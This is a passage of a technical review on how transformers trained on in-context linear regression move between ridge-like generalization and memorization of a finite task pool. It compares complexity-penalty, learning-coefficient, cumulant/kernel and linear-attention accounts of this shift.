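Early in training N is small, C(M) dominates, and the learner predicts like ridge. The evidence term grows with N and eventually overtakes C(M). Setting η to zero gives the time to transience, the step at which the two predictors have equal weight:

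$$N^*(M)=\left[\frac{C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

A larger pool delays this step because it raises C(M), since there is more to store, and lowers ΔL(M), since dMMSE needs more examples to find the right vector. The exponent magnifies both effects. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in the brackets would quadruple N\*. Once the pool takes up most of the compressed file, C(M) grows roughly as M^β, so N\* grows faster than the pool whenever β exceeds 1 − α.

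On this account, the diversity threshold is the pool size at which N\* exceeds the length of the run. Longer training would raise it, but slowly. If N\* grew as M², a run four times as long would double the threshold, which is one step in the sweeps of Raventós and colleagues.

In the regression experiments, by contrast, turning times grew more slowly than the pool, so the regression runs so far don't support the faster growth that the theory predicts. They don't directly contradict the formula either, because a turning time marks the step at which a model begins to move away from ridge, whereas N\* is the later point at which it is halfway to dMMSE.

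### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula under conditions that varied in task dimension, context length and MLP width. For each condition, they trained eleven transformers on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks and saved checkpoints during training. They fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs at 80 percent of the combinations of pool size and training time, then checked the formula on the other 20 percent. They report 72 conditions across regression, classification and the urn problem, though the settings in their appendix add up to 66.

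In regression, the formula's predictions match the transformers' with a mean R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. The mean agreement is 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation is 0.97 in the urn problem. The formula has three fitted parameters, while an earlier method, which fits a separate mixing weight for every pool size and training time, would need more than 900 for many of these conditions. Removing a parameter makes the fit worse. Without β, the formula penalizes complexity far more than the transformers do, and without α, it memorizes much faster than they do.

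The regression score is less impressive than it looks, because ridge and dMMSE mostly agree with each other. For D = 8, 32 examples and the noise level used in the experiments, a rough calculation (not a published figure) gives an R² of about 0.9 between the two predictors on pool sequences, averaged over all positions. A formula that always picked the wrong predictor would therefore also score about 0.9.

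They also report that p correlates with the relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three problems, although they never fitted it to the relative distance. This is not independent evidence, because the relative distance is the mixing weight, by the earlier algebra, and a formula that reproduces the outputs well must also reproduce the relative distance.

The fit covers only sequences from the pool. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested whether the same weight p describes a transformer's predictions for vectors outside the pool, and they leave new tasks to later work.

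They checked the formula's more distinctive predictions only on the urn problem, where a one-layer transformer estimates the proportions of eight types of ball:

- The relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and it does.
- Behaviour should change fastest near the boundary where η = 0. The curves fitted to the relative distance do bend most sharply there.
- The time to transience should grow faster than in proportion to the pool. The measurements follow the predicted curve except in the longest runs.

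### Wider networks and the complexity penalty

The transformers with wider MLPs memorize more. Wurgaft and colleagues find that the fitted β falls roughly exponentially as the width grows, and they suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less. The maps they show for each width also come from the urn problem. Their training details list three widths (32, 256 and 512 neurons), too few to distinguish an exponential from other falling curves.

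In regression, the effect of model size looks weaker. Carroll and colleagues trained four versions of their 2-layer transformer, with embeddings and MLPs of 128 to 512 dimensions. The pool size at which the models ended up acting like ridge regression rose only slightly with model size. Raventós and colleagues' earlier results on width were also mixed.

### Complexity measured on the trained network

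Carroll and colleagues measured the complexity of the trained transformer itself, rather than that of a program that computes the same predictor. They used the local learning coefficient (LLC), a quantity from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

Near a parameter setting w\* at a local minimum of the loss, the volume of settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches 0, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If the loss around w\* is an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, the volume shrinks as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Each direction along which the loss stays constant lowers λ by ½. The parameters of a network with a low λ can therefore change in many ways without affecting its loss, and Carroll and colleagues describe λ as an effective parameter count.

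The LLC matters because of a formula by the statistician Sumio Watanabe for Bayesian learning. After n samples, the log-probability of the region around a solution is approximately −nℓ − λ log n, where ℓ is the solution's average loss. Comparing dMMSE with ridge gives log-odds in favour of dMMSE of

$$n\,(\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{\text{dMMSE}})-(\lambda_{\text{dMMSE}}-\lambda_{\text{ridge}})\log n.$$

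The evidence grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only as log n. If dMMSE has the higher λ, ridge is favored at first, but dMMSE is always favored eventually. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the penalty stays fixed and the evidence grows more slowly than the training time.

Carroll and colleagues expected the outcome to depend on the size of the pool. With a small pool, dMMSE should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so the model should go straight to dMMSE. With a medium pool, dMMSE should be more accurate but more complex, so the model should approach ridge first and then move to dMMSE. With a large pool, dMMSE should be much more complex and only slightly more accurate, so the model should stay at ridge until the end of the run.

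Their models' behaviour fits this order. With pools of 16 to 128 vectors, the loss on new tasks fell towards ridge's and then rose to dMMSE's. With 6 or 8 vectors the fall was only partial, and with 182 or 256 the later rise was only partial. They caution that the formula describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent, and claim only that training follows a similar trade-off.

### What the LLC measurements show

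They estimated the LLC by sampling parameter settings near w\* with a noisy form of gradient descent that also pulls the samples back towards w\*:

$$\hat\lambda=b\,\bigl(\text{mean loss of the samples}-\text{loss at }w^*\bigr).$$

The constant b controls how far the samples stray. When the loss is quadratic around its minimum, each direction adds 1/(2b) to the mean loss, so the estimate comes out at d/2, as it should. The estimate for each network used b = 30 and eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 steps of each chain discarded.

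For small pools, where models end at dMMSE, the estimated LLC rises with pool size. It passes the value for a model trained on unlimited tasks at about the pool size where models first start to approach ridge before ending at dMMSE. For large pools, the LLC settles at the unlimited-task value. Both results match the prediction.

Above a pool of 32, the LLC of the memorizing models stops rising. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the transformers approximate dMMSE incompletely. The plateau also creates a problem for the explanation. Between pools of 32 and 128, the training step with the lowest loss on new tasks moves from about 3,200 to about 14,700. If the complexity of dMMSE stays level over that range, the delay has to come from a smaller loss gap between ridge and dMMSE. By a rough calculation, that gap shrinks by less than a fifth, far too little to explain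 a more than fourfold delay. The learning rate was still rising during these steps, which makes the mismatch larger.

The prediction for large pools remains untested because no model trained on a large pool ended at dMMSE, so there was no memorizing network to measure. The estimates for the smallest pools are also uncertain because some of the sampling chains for those networks had not converged.

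Carroll and colleagues also tracked the LLC during training. In models trained on the smaller of the medium pools, it jumped at about the time they began to move away from ridge, as expected if a more complex solution was replacing a simpler one. For larger pools, the jump was weak or absent, and the move away from ridge coincided with a general decline in the LLC that affected every model, including the one trained on unlimited tasks. Earlier work on a similar transformer found that many weights collapsed to zero during such a decline. This might make further change difficult. If so, models could stay at ridge because they have become less able to learn, regardless of the balance between loss and complexity.

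### Does the penalty explain the choice?

Wurgaft and colleagues fit the penalty parameter β to the results of each condition separately, so when wider networks memorize more, the fitted β changes to match. A penalty fitted this way can describe a preference for simple predictors without explaining it. Their account would explain the width result if they could calculate β for a new width before training a network that wide.

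The good fit in regression is also weak evidence that program length is the right measure. The compressed size of dMMSE grows nearly linearly with the pool size M, so almost any measure that grows steadily with M would give a similar curve, including the number of stored vectors or the time the network needs to learn them. The ablations compare the formula only with simpler versions of itself, so they cannot distinguish program length from these alternatives.

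There are also reasons to doubt that a compressor measures what a transformer finds costly:

- **Library functions are free.** The compressed files leave out the PyTorch library, so matrix inversion costs almost nothing. A transformer has no such function and has to approximate the inverse with several layers of ordinary operations. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that some library operations may be cheaper for a transformer than others.
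- **Compressors keep every digit.** At single precision, a vector in eight dimensions takes 256 bits before compression. By the earlier estimate, about 25 bits are enough to store it with an error well below the noise.
- **The measure failed in one case.** In three classification conditions, the transformers memorized small pools although the two predictors had nearly equal losses and compressed sizes. To fit these conditions, they multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by 5.

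The account also assumes that ridge is one of the candidates. The formula doesn't apply at the start of training, when a transformer resembles neither predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it to regression only after the best mixture of ridge and dMMSE matches the transformer to within 10 percent of the range between the smallest and largest mismatch. By then the network already behaves something like ridge, so the formula can describe when the transformer switches from ridge to dMMSE but not how training produced the ridge-like behavior.

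A preference for simplicity can still supply part of the missing argument. Because the pool is a random draw from the Gaussian, ridge is on average the most accurate predictor that stores nothing about the pool. Always predicting zero is even simpler, but its loss is so much higher that a little evidence rules it out.

Predictors that store only part of the pool are harder to exclude. Suppose a learner could also store any m of the M vectors and use ridge for the rest. The gain in evidence is roughly proportional to m. The fitted β is evidently below 1, since the formula penalizes complexity too heavily without it, so each additional vector adds less to the penalty than the one before. The best choice is therefore always to store nothing or everything. This follows from the formula but is not a published result. However, Gibson and colleagues found that transformers trained on Markov chains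 memorize only some of a large pool. Either the complexity penalty has a different shape there, or the trade-off does not determine how much a network stores.

Carroll and colleagues provide direct evidence that two predictors are enough. They collected the predictions of all their models throughout training, on 512 sequences from the one vector that every pool contained, and looked for the main directions in which these predictions varied. The second direction separated ridge from dMMSE, even though the analysis included neither predictor. Predictions made after two to four examples contributed most to this direction. But the first two directions account for only 27.5 percent of the variation, so they leave out much of what the models do.

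*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) offers a rival explanation that doesn't rely on a preference for simplicity. In this account, separate memorizing and generalizing circuits compete, and each learns more slowly once the other has reduced the loss. However, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, 2025) finds that such circuits can share parts and help each other.

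In Turnbull and Simon's account, a model is always learning dMMSE, so ridge is not a separate candidate. A partly trained model passes near ridge on the way to dMMSE but typically doesn't match ridge exactly.

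## Is ridge regression an unfinished version of the memorizing predictor?

Turnbull and Simon argue that ridge regression is very nearly an unfinished version of dMMSE, the memorizing predictor. They write dMMSE as a sum of terms, ordered from simple to complicated, and show that the simplest terms add up to something like ridge regression. A model that has learned only those terms does fairly well on new weight vectors, but further training adds the remaining terms and makes it do worse on them. They develop the argument for kernel regression, where theory gives the order in which a model learns the terms, and then test one consequence on transformers.

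### What a kernel learns first

Kernel regression treats the whole context as one long input z. With K complete pairs followed by a query (an x without its target), z contains (D + 1)K + D numbers, or 152 for K = 16 and D = 8. A kernel k(z, z′) is a fixed measure of how similar two contexts are. From N training contexts z₁, …, z_N, the method builds the prediction

$$f(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{N}a_m\,k(z,z_m)$$

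and fits the coefficients a_m by least squares with a penalty δ. The similarity measure never changes during training, so the model does no feature learning: it cannot develop new internal representations of its input, as a transformer can.

For a given distribution of inputs, every kernel has a list of basic functions, its eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ_i. We can write the target as a weighted sum of these functions. After N contexts, the kernel has learned roughly the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + ζ) of the i-th component, where ζ solves

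$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta}+\frac{\delta}{\zeta}=N.$$

The fractions add up to at most N, so a small training set is enough to learn only a few components. The kernel learns those with the largest eigenvalues first. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) derives this order, and *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) finds that a theory of this kind also predicts the error of wide neural networks well.

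For common kernels, the components with large eigenvalues are simple polynomials. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the data are Gaussian and the kernel is wide compared with the data, the eigenfunctions approach Hermite polynomials and the eigenvalues fall steeply with the polynomial's degree. Contexts from a pool of several tasks are not Gaussian, so Turnbull and Simon adapt the method by taking all polynomials of each degree and subtracting whatever the lower degrees already express. They only sketch a proof, but the result agrees well with numerically computed eigenfunctions for pools of 1, 4, 16 and 256 tasks. The formula for learning curves fails when D = 1 but works in the higher dimensions they tried.

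The kernel trains on sequences from the pool, so it approximates the conditional mean of the target given the context, which is dMMSE. Training does not use ridge regression.

### Sorting dMMSE by degree

The degree of a term is the number of context entries it multiplies together, counting the query. The toy pool of two slopes, +1 and −1, shows how the terms arise. Write S for the sum of x·y over the examples. The squared slope is 1 for both candidates, so only S distinguishes them, and the dMMSE estimate of the slope is

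$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{S}{\sigma^2}\right)=u-\frac{u^3}{3}+\frac{2u^5}{15}-\dots,\qquad u=\frac{S}{\sigma^2}.$$

Each factor of S contributes one x and one y, and the prediction multiplies the estimate by the query, so the three terms have degrees 3, 7 and 11. With a Gaussian prior on the slope, the estimate is S/(Σx² + σ²), which has no cubic or higher term in S.

The difference comes from the cumulants of the two priors, which are the coefficients in the expansion of log E[exp(t·w)] with w drawn from the prior. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, this logarithm is exactly t·μ + ½tᵀΣt, so every cumulant after the covariance is zero. For the two slopes it is log cosh t, whose derivative is the tanh above. The −u³/3 comes from the fourth cumulant, the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to a Gaussian's. Here it equals −2, the lowest value possible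 for a variable with variance 1.

The pattern in D dimensions is the same. A cumulant of order r first enters in full at degree 2r − 1:

| Degree | Pool statistic | What the term uses from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean | nothing; it multiplies the pool mean by the query |
| 3 | covariance | the sum of y·x |
| 5 | skewness | products of two such sums |
| 7 | kurtosis | products of three such sums |

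The even-degree terms vanish because changing the sign of both x and y in an example leaves its evidence about w unchanged, while changing the sign of the query reverses the prediction.

A random pool of M vectors has some skewness and kurtosis by accident. Each entry shrinks roughly as M^−½. Suppose we set all cumulants after the covariance to zero, which amounts to replacing the pool with a Gaussian that has the pool's mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂. dMMSE then becomes

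$$\bigl(X^\top X+\sigma^2\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigr)^{-1}\bigl(X^\top y+\sigma^2\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu\bigr).$$

If the pool has mean zero and identity covariance, this is exactly the ridge predictor. In this sense, ridge is an incomplete version of dMMSE.

### How much of ridge does degree 3 contain?

Kernels, however, truncate dMMSE by degree rather than by cumulant. Ridge regression inverts XᵀX + σ²I, so its expansion has terms of every odd degree. Stopping at degree 3 keeps only a constant multiple of Xᵀy, the sum of y·x.

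To find the best constant, ignore the noise and take inputs with variance 1. Given the true vector w, the average of Xᵀy is Kw, and its average squared length is K(K + D + 1)‖w‖². The multiple of Xᵀy that comes closest to w on average is therefore Xᵀy/(K + D + 1), and its mean is

$$\frac{K}{K+D+1}\,w.$$

With K = 16 and D = 8 the factor is 16/25, or 0.64. Noise of 0.25 lowers it to about 0.63.

The shrinkage matters because the inputs in a short context are far from evenly spread, and Xᵀy varies with them. Expanding the ridge formula around XᵀX = K·I gives Xᵀy/(K + σ²) as the first term. This estimate is almost right on average but varies more than the shrunken version. By a rough calculation, its squared error is about 4.5, against 2.9 for the shrunken version. Turnbull and Simon warn in an appendix that the terms of a series expansion are not the components a kernel learns.

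Predicting zero gives an error of 8, so the degree-3 predictor, with an error of 2.9, removes nearly two thirds of it. But its error is still at least about ten times that of ridge, which is below 0.29 by the least-squares limit used earlier. The size of the remaining error depends on the ratio of K to D. Raventós and colleagues kept K = 2D when they raised the dimension, so the factor never exceeds 2/3. With D = 8, it would take about 170 examples for the factor to reach 0.95.

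Some degree-5 terms help too. One multiplies Xᵀy by the deviation of XᵀX from its average, which is the first correction for uneven inputs. Turnbull and Simon calculate that it adds K(D + 1)/((K + D + 1)(K + D + 3)), about 0.21 here, for a total of 0.85. The remaining error would be about 1.2, four times ridge's. In a kernel, though, this term competes with the degree-5 terms that carry the pool's skewness and pull predictions towards the pool.

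### Experiments with fixed features

The kernel experiment uses D = 5, K = 7, noise variance 0.1 and a pool of 16 vectors. As the number of training contexts grows, the predicted error on the pool falls steadily to dMMSE's error. On new vectors, the predicted error falls towards ridge's while the kernel learns the degree-3 term, then rises to dMMSE's. Measured errors agree closely with the prediction up to 50,000 contexts, the largest number that was feasible to run. The rise occurs beyond that point, so it appears only in the predicted curve, which extends to 10¹² contexts.

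Two choices make this result look cleaner than the general case. Turnbull and Simon remove most of the irrelevant polynomials from the kernel in advance, so it needs fewer samples. More importantly, they adjust the inputs of each context so that XᵀX is exactly a multiple of the identity. Ridge is then a multiple of Xᵀy. This removes the loss described by K/(K + D + 1), which would otherwise leave a factor of 0.54 here.

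Random-feature networks can train on far more sequences, enough to show the later rise in practice. With D = 4, K = 5 and a pool of 8 vectors, the error on new vectors dropped below that of dMMSE after between 10⁵ and 10⁶ training sequences. It was lowest when the network had finished learning the degree-3 term. After about 10⁷ sequences the degree-5 terms appeared and the error climbed back towards that of dMMSE. This transience occurred in a network whose features cannot change, so transience does not require circuits that form during training and compete.

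#### Four tasks in three dimensions

The most striking run uses only four training vectors, with D = 3. Turnbull and Simon chose them to have mean zero and identity covariance, which takes at least D + 1 vectors. Four vectors that meet these conditions must be the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Apart from a rotation, they are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

After about a million sequences, the network began to fit the degree-3 term and became nearly as good as ridge on vectors from the whole Gaussian. It still had not memorized the four vectors by the end of the run, after about 800 million sequences. A transformer trained on an ordinary pool this small would memorize it.

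The experiment is a single trial with a context of 96 examples. This long context raises K/(K + D + 1) to 0.96 and leaves little to gain from memorizing, since the degree-3 solution's error is already only about 4 percent of the signal variance. In the theory, the coefficients tied to the pool's higher cumulants also shrink as 1/K. So the experiment shows that four tasks can be enough for a fixed-feature network to generalize, under conditions that strongly favour generalization.

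#### The sweep over pool size

The earlier sweep has similar limits. In it, the network's error on new vectors moved from that of dMMSE towards that of ridge as the number of tasks rose from 4 to 64. The appendix gives each input coordinate a variance of 1/32 for this sweep, not the 1/8 in the main text, so the signal and the noise have equal variance. With fifteen examples, the information bound is then only about 6 bits, enough to distinguish about 70 vectors, compared with 5,000 using the main text's variance. A perfect memorizer would therefore also begin to resemble ridge at around 64 tasks.

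Training in the sweep also stopped as soon as the error on new vectors came within 0.01 of the best degree-3 solution. The curves show what that solution achieves at each pool size, but they cannot show the effect of more data, which is what the diversity threshold describes. The sweep therefore reproduces the gradual drift towards ridge but does not test the threshold.

### Transformers and the pool's kurtosis

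If models memorize through higher cumulants, removing those cumulants from the pool should delay memorization even when the number of tasks stays the same. Turnbull and Simon tested this with 12-layer transformers of width 256 in the original setting of D = 8 and K = 16. Every pool had 256 vectors with mean zero and identity covariance. Each model trained at a constant learning rate for 300,000 steps of 64 sequences each, about 19 million sequences in all.

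The experiment used three kinds of pool. One was a random Gaussian draw, recentred and rescaled. Each of the other two contained 128 vectors w and their negatives −w, which makes the skewness and every other odd cumulant zero. An optimizer then moved the vectors to reduce the kurtosis to 0.3 times its starting value in one of these pools and to nearly zero in the other.

The table gives the size of each statistic as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last column is a rough calculation, not a published result. In eight dimensions, the kurtosis of M random Gaussian vectors has a typical size of √(7920/M). For M = 256 this is 5.6, consistent with the reported values.

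| Pool of 256 vectors | Skewness | Kurtosis | Random pool with the same kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 256 |
| Mirrored, kurtosis reduced | 0 | 2.39 | about 1,400 |
| Mirrored, kurtosis removed | 0 | at most 0.002 | about 2 billion |

All three models first approached ridge regression. The model with the random pool then began to memorize. The one with reduced kurtosis did so later, and the one without kurtosis still behaved like ridge at the end of the run.

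Each pool had the same number of vectors, so a storage limit cannot explain the delays. The benefit of memorizing was also about the same. Turnbull and Simon plot the dMMSE error for each pool, and the differences are too small to account for the delays. Without the kurtosis, dMMSE keeps most of its advantage over ridge, but that advantage comes from more complicated terms. In a mirrored pool, the next available cumulant is the sixth, which first enters in full at degree 11.

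This doesn't fit well with the idea that program length decides when a network memorizes. A program for a mirrored pool needs to store only 128 vectors and a rule to flip their signs, so it should be shorter than a program for a random pool. With nearly equal losses, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would then predict that the mirrored pools are memorized no later than the random one, but the transformers memorized them later. Their file compressors might not detect the mirror symmetry, in which case the formula predicts that all three pools are memorized at about the same time, which doesn't match the result either.

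The experiment doesn't completely isolate kurtosis. Only the random pool has skewness, and no mirrored pool had the random pool's full kurtosis, so the delay between the random pool and the one with reduced kurtosis could come partly from the missing skewness. The optimizer also reduced the sixth cumulants while it adjusted the fourth. The comparison between the two mirrored pools is cleaner, and it supports the claim that the shape of the pool affects when memorization starts.

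### Is it how Gaussian the pool is, or how many tasks it holds?

Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how close the pool is to a Gaussian, not on how many tasks it has. Taken literally, the first half of this conclusion is contradicted by the tetrahedron. Each coordinate of its four vectors is always 1 or −1, which is about as far from a Gaussian as a distribution with that mean and variance can be, yet the network generalized. The pool had the same mean and covariance as a Gaussian, and its higher cumulants did no harm because the network had not yet learned the terms that use them.

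The second half of the claim also needs a qualification, because size controls the cumulants in ordinary random pools. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models moved from memorizing to generalizing with larger pools in every setting they tried, but such sweeps change the pool's size and shape together, so they can't separate the two effects. Only a designed pool can do that, and its size limits how Gaussian it can be. The 128 free vectors have 1,024 coordinates, which is enough to cancel the 330 distinct entries of the kurtosis, but in general not the 1,716 of the sixth cumulant as well. No finite pool can have all its higher cumulants equal to zero. A better version of the claim would be that the number of tasks matters mainly through the pool's statistics.

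The account is harder to reconcile with the diversity threshold. If it is right, a model eventually memorizes any finite pool it is trained on, and a larger pool only delays this. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more data moves a model towards ridge, and that the threshold did not change in runs of a billion sequences. Turnbull and Simon trained transformers on at most 256 vectors, less than a tenth of even the small model's threshold, so their experiments don't show what happens at the threshold.

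The cumulants shrink as M^−½, so if memorization began at a time inversely proportional to their size, the onset time would grow as M^0.5. That is close to the exponent of 0.47 that Raventós and colleagues measured for pools of up to 1,024 vectors, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since Carroll and colleagues' models gave about 0.7. A smooth law like this still has trouble with the larger pools, because it predicts turns to memorization that the long runs did not show. Pools drawn from a Laplace distribution are a further problem, because their kurtosis doesn't vanish as the pool grows, yet using them hardly changed the threshold.

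A direct test would compare transformers trained on the pool of 256 whose kurtosis is 2.39 with transformers trained on a random pool of about 1,400 vectors, ideally also mirrored. If the pool's shape is what matters, both should begin to memorize at about the same time.

### From kernels to transformers

Kernel theory doesn't predict that a smaller kurtosis delays memorization, because the learned fraction λ_i/(λ_i + ζ) doesn't depend on the size of a component in the target. A kernel would learn a weak degree-7 term at the same sample size as a strong one, with only a smaller rise in error on new vectors. If the term is absent, memorization has to wait for higher degrees, so the theory does account for the pool without kurtosis. The later start with reduced kurtosis is what one would expect from a network that builds its features during training, because such a network usually takes longer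 to find a weaker signal.

The random-feature network and the transformer generally differ in when they begin to memorize. The random-feature network needed about 10⁷ sequences to begin memorizing 8 vectors in four dimensions, while the transformer began to memorize 256 vectors in eight dimensions within 19 million. Karkada and colleagues found that ordinary multi-layer networks that learn features learn polynomials in the order given by the kernel's eigenvalues, each in a time proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. Gradient descent on fixed features takes a time proportional to 1/λ, so feature learning would preserve the order but greatly shorten the time needed to learn complicated terms.

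*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel with a feature learner, using 1.2 million training prompts spread over pools of 24 to 192 tasks. In both, a larger pool narrows the gap between errors on pool tasks and new tasks. The kernel improves on new tasks but predicts worse on the pool, while the feature learner mainly improves on new tasks. Results from kernels may therefore overstate how much accuracy on the pool a model must lose to generalize.

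Independent evidence suggests that other networks learn low-order statistics first. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tests networks on artificial data that match the training set only in low-order statistics, such as the mean and covariance. The networks do well on these data early in training but not later, much as regression models lose their ability on new vectors. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports that transformers trained on text first use interactions among few tokens and later among more. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), image-generating networks learn in the same order, and making them wider and deeper helps them learn the higher-order statistics. If this effect of size carries over to regression, the delay from removing kurtosis would depend on the size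 of the transformer.

All of this makes it plausible that transformers learn the pool's cumulants in order, but they are not degree-3 predictors. Above the diversity threshold, they come close to ridge with K = 2D, where a predictor that stopped at degree 3 would have about ten times ridge's error. They must therefore have learned the terms of degree 5, 7 and beyond that correct for uneven inputs, but not the terms of the same degrees that carry the pool's skewness and kurtosis. A kernel learns its components in order of degree, so it would start learning both kinds at about the same stage. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with feature learning often pick up the useful degree-5 term early when the pool has little skewness, but they do not test this, and their theory does not yet explain why a transformer would learn the first kind of term and leave out the second.

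## What happens in models that cannot memorize the pool?

Some simplified models cannot represent dMMSE no matter how long they train. Their errors, which can be calculated almost exactly, also change qualitatively as the pool grows past about D vectors. In the original setting, D is eight, while the full transformer's diversity threshold is over 16,000.

### Linear attention

The main theory is in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, by Yue Lu, Mary Letey and colleagues. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. It scores every position against the current one, passes the scores through a softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average the positions' contents. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights.

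In the regression problem, the score between the new input x and an example input x_i is a sum of products of their coordinates with learned coefficients. The layer multiplies this score by y_i and adds up the results. Lu and colleagues scale the inputs so that w·x has variance 1, and they set to zero some weights that should not help by symmetry. The prediction is then x·ŵ, with

$$\hat w=A\,z+b\,\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}y_i^2,\qquad z=\frac{D}{K}X^\top y.$$

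The model learns only the matrix A and the vector b. In long contexts, the average of y² is nearly the same for every sequence, so b works as a constant that can hold the mean of the pool.

The model therefore applies one fixed linear map to Xᵀy. Linear attention cannot compute dMMSE, which requires a softmax over the pool vectors, or the ridge predictor, which requires inverting a matrix that differs between contexts. The best it can do is essentially the degree-3 predictor from the previous section.

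This restriction makes training solvable because the prediction is linear in the D(D + 1) entries of A and b. Minimizing squared error with a small penalty on these entries is therefore a ridge regression. Each training sequence is one data point, and its features are the products of each coordinate of x with each coordinate of z and with the average of y². This regression fits the model's weights to all the training sequences, whereas the ridge predictor estimates w from a single sequence.

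### The error on pool tasks and new tasks

Lu and colleagues let the dimension D grow while keeping K/D, κ = M/D and τ = N/D² fixed, where K is the number of examples in a context, M is the number of weight vectors in the pool and N is the number of training sequences. K and M scale with D because it takes on the order of D examples to determine a weight vector and on the order of D weight vectors to estimate the pool's covariance. N scales with D² because A has D² entries to learn.

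In this limit, z equals w plus noise of variance q = (1 + σ²)D/K in each coordinate. Most of this noise comes from the uneven inputs in a short context. The pool matters only through its mean, which has a negligible effect at this scale, and its second-moment matrix R, the average of wwᵀ over the pool. With unlimited sequences, the best A is R(R + qI)⁻¹. In a direction where R has eigenvalue r, the model multiplies the component of z by s = r/(r + q), which is zero where the pool has no variance.

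Write ⟨·⟩ for an average over the D eigenvalues of R. For N > D² and a vanishing penalty, the published formulas rearrange to

$$E_{\text{pool}}=\frac{\tau}{\tau-1}E_0,\qquad E_0=\sigma^2+\Bigl\langle\frac{qr}{r+q}\Bigr\rangle,$$

$$E_{\text{new}}=\sigma^2+\bigl\langle(1-s)^2+q s^2\bigr\rangle+\frac{1+q}{\tau-1}\Bigl\langle\frac{1}{r+q}\Bigr\rangle E_0.$$

In the new-task error, (1 − s)² comes from shrinking the weight vector, qs² comes from the noise that remains after shrinkage, and the last term comes from learning A from a finite number of sequences. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic arguments about random matrices, but simulations at D = 100 agree closely with the result.

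The table lists errors calculated from these formulas, not published values. The calculations assume unlimited sequences, K = 2D and noise at 1/32 of the signal variance, as in the experiment of Raventós and colleagues. Errors exclude the noise and are given as fractions of the signal variance.

| Pool size | Linear attention, pool tasks | Linear attention, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| D/2 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
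| D | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 2D | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 8D | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Linear attention never comes near the error of either ridge or dMMSE. The ridge predictor's error is about 0.03 in this setting. With a pool of D/2 vectors and this many examples, dMMSE would find the right vector and have almost no error on pool tasks. With a small pool, the model memorizes only which directions the pool vectors span.

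### Where the transition falls

The change in the table is gradual. It becomes sharp when K/D and N/D² both grow without limit in a fixed proportion. The gap between the two errors then approaches

$$E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{pool}}\to\Bigl(1-\frac MD\Bigr)\Bigl(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{KD}{N}\Bigr)\quad\text{for }M<D,$$

and zero for M > D. A pool of M < D vectors leaves D − M directions in which no training task has any component, and long contexts can't help a model that has learned to ignore those directions.

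The paper prints this formula with N/(KD) in place of KD/N. Expanding the paper's full error formula gives KD/N, and only KD/N agrees with the paper's result that the new-task error grows without bound as contexts lengthen, with N fixed and M below D. Lu and colleagues attribute that divergence to the vanishing penalty.

At finite context lengths, the gap falls off as D/M for large pools, much faster than dMMSE's does.

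### Double descent in the number of sequences

Training to the exact minimum on a fixed set of N sequences produces a second effect. With long contexts and an unlimited pool, the error on new tasks, noise included, is

$$E_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}1-\tau+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{1-\tau}&\tau<1\\[2mm]\dfrac{\sigma^2\tau}{\tau-1}&\tau>1.\end{cases}$$

With σ² = 0.01, the error is 0.52 at τ = 0.5, falls to 0.20 at τ = 0.9, rises above 1 at τ = 0.99, and falls to 0.02 at τ = 2. This fall, rise and second fall is called double descent. With fewer than about D² sequences, many choices of A reproduce every training target. Near D², the targets nearly determine A, and fitting the noise exactly requires very large weights. With more sequences, the model can no longer fit all the noise and averages it out. A larger penalty flattens the peak.

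None of this applies to the pool experiments of Raventós and colleagues, which use 128 million sequences (τ = 2 million) and never repeat one. Lu and colleagues expect no double descent when every sequence is new.

### Do trained transformers follow the theory?

Lu and colleagues trained several networks, ranging from unsimplified linear attention to three blocks of softmax attention and MLPs, on fixed sets of sequences until the training error stopped falling, typically for 10,000 passes through the data. With an unlimited pool and K = D, all the networks showed double descent, and error curves for D = 20, 40 and 80 roughly coincided when plotted against N/D². The location of the peak grew as a power of D, with an exponent between 1.66 and 2.13 depending on the network. The theoretical value is 2.

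In a two-block transformer trained on 10D² sequences, the gap between error on new tasks and error on in-pool tasks approached zero at a pool size somewhat below D. This suggests that the stronger architecture may need fewer tasks.

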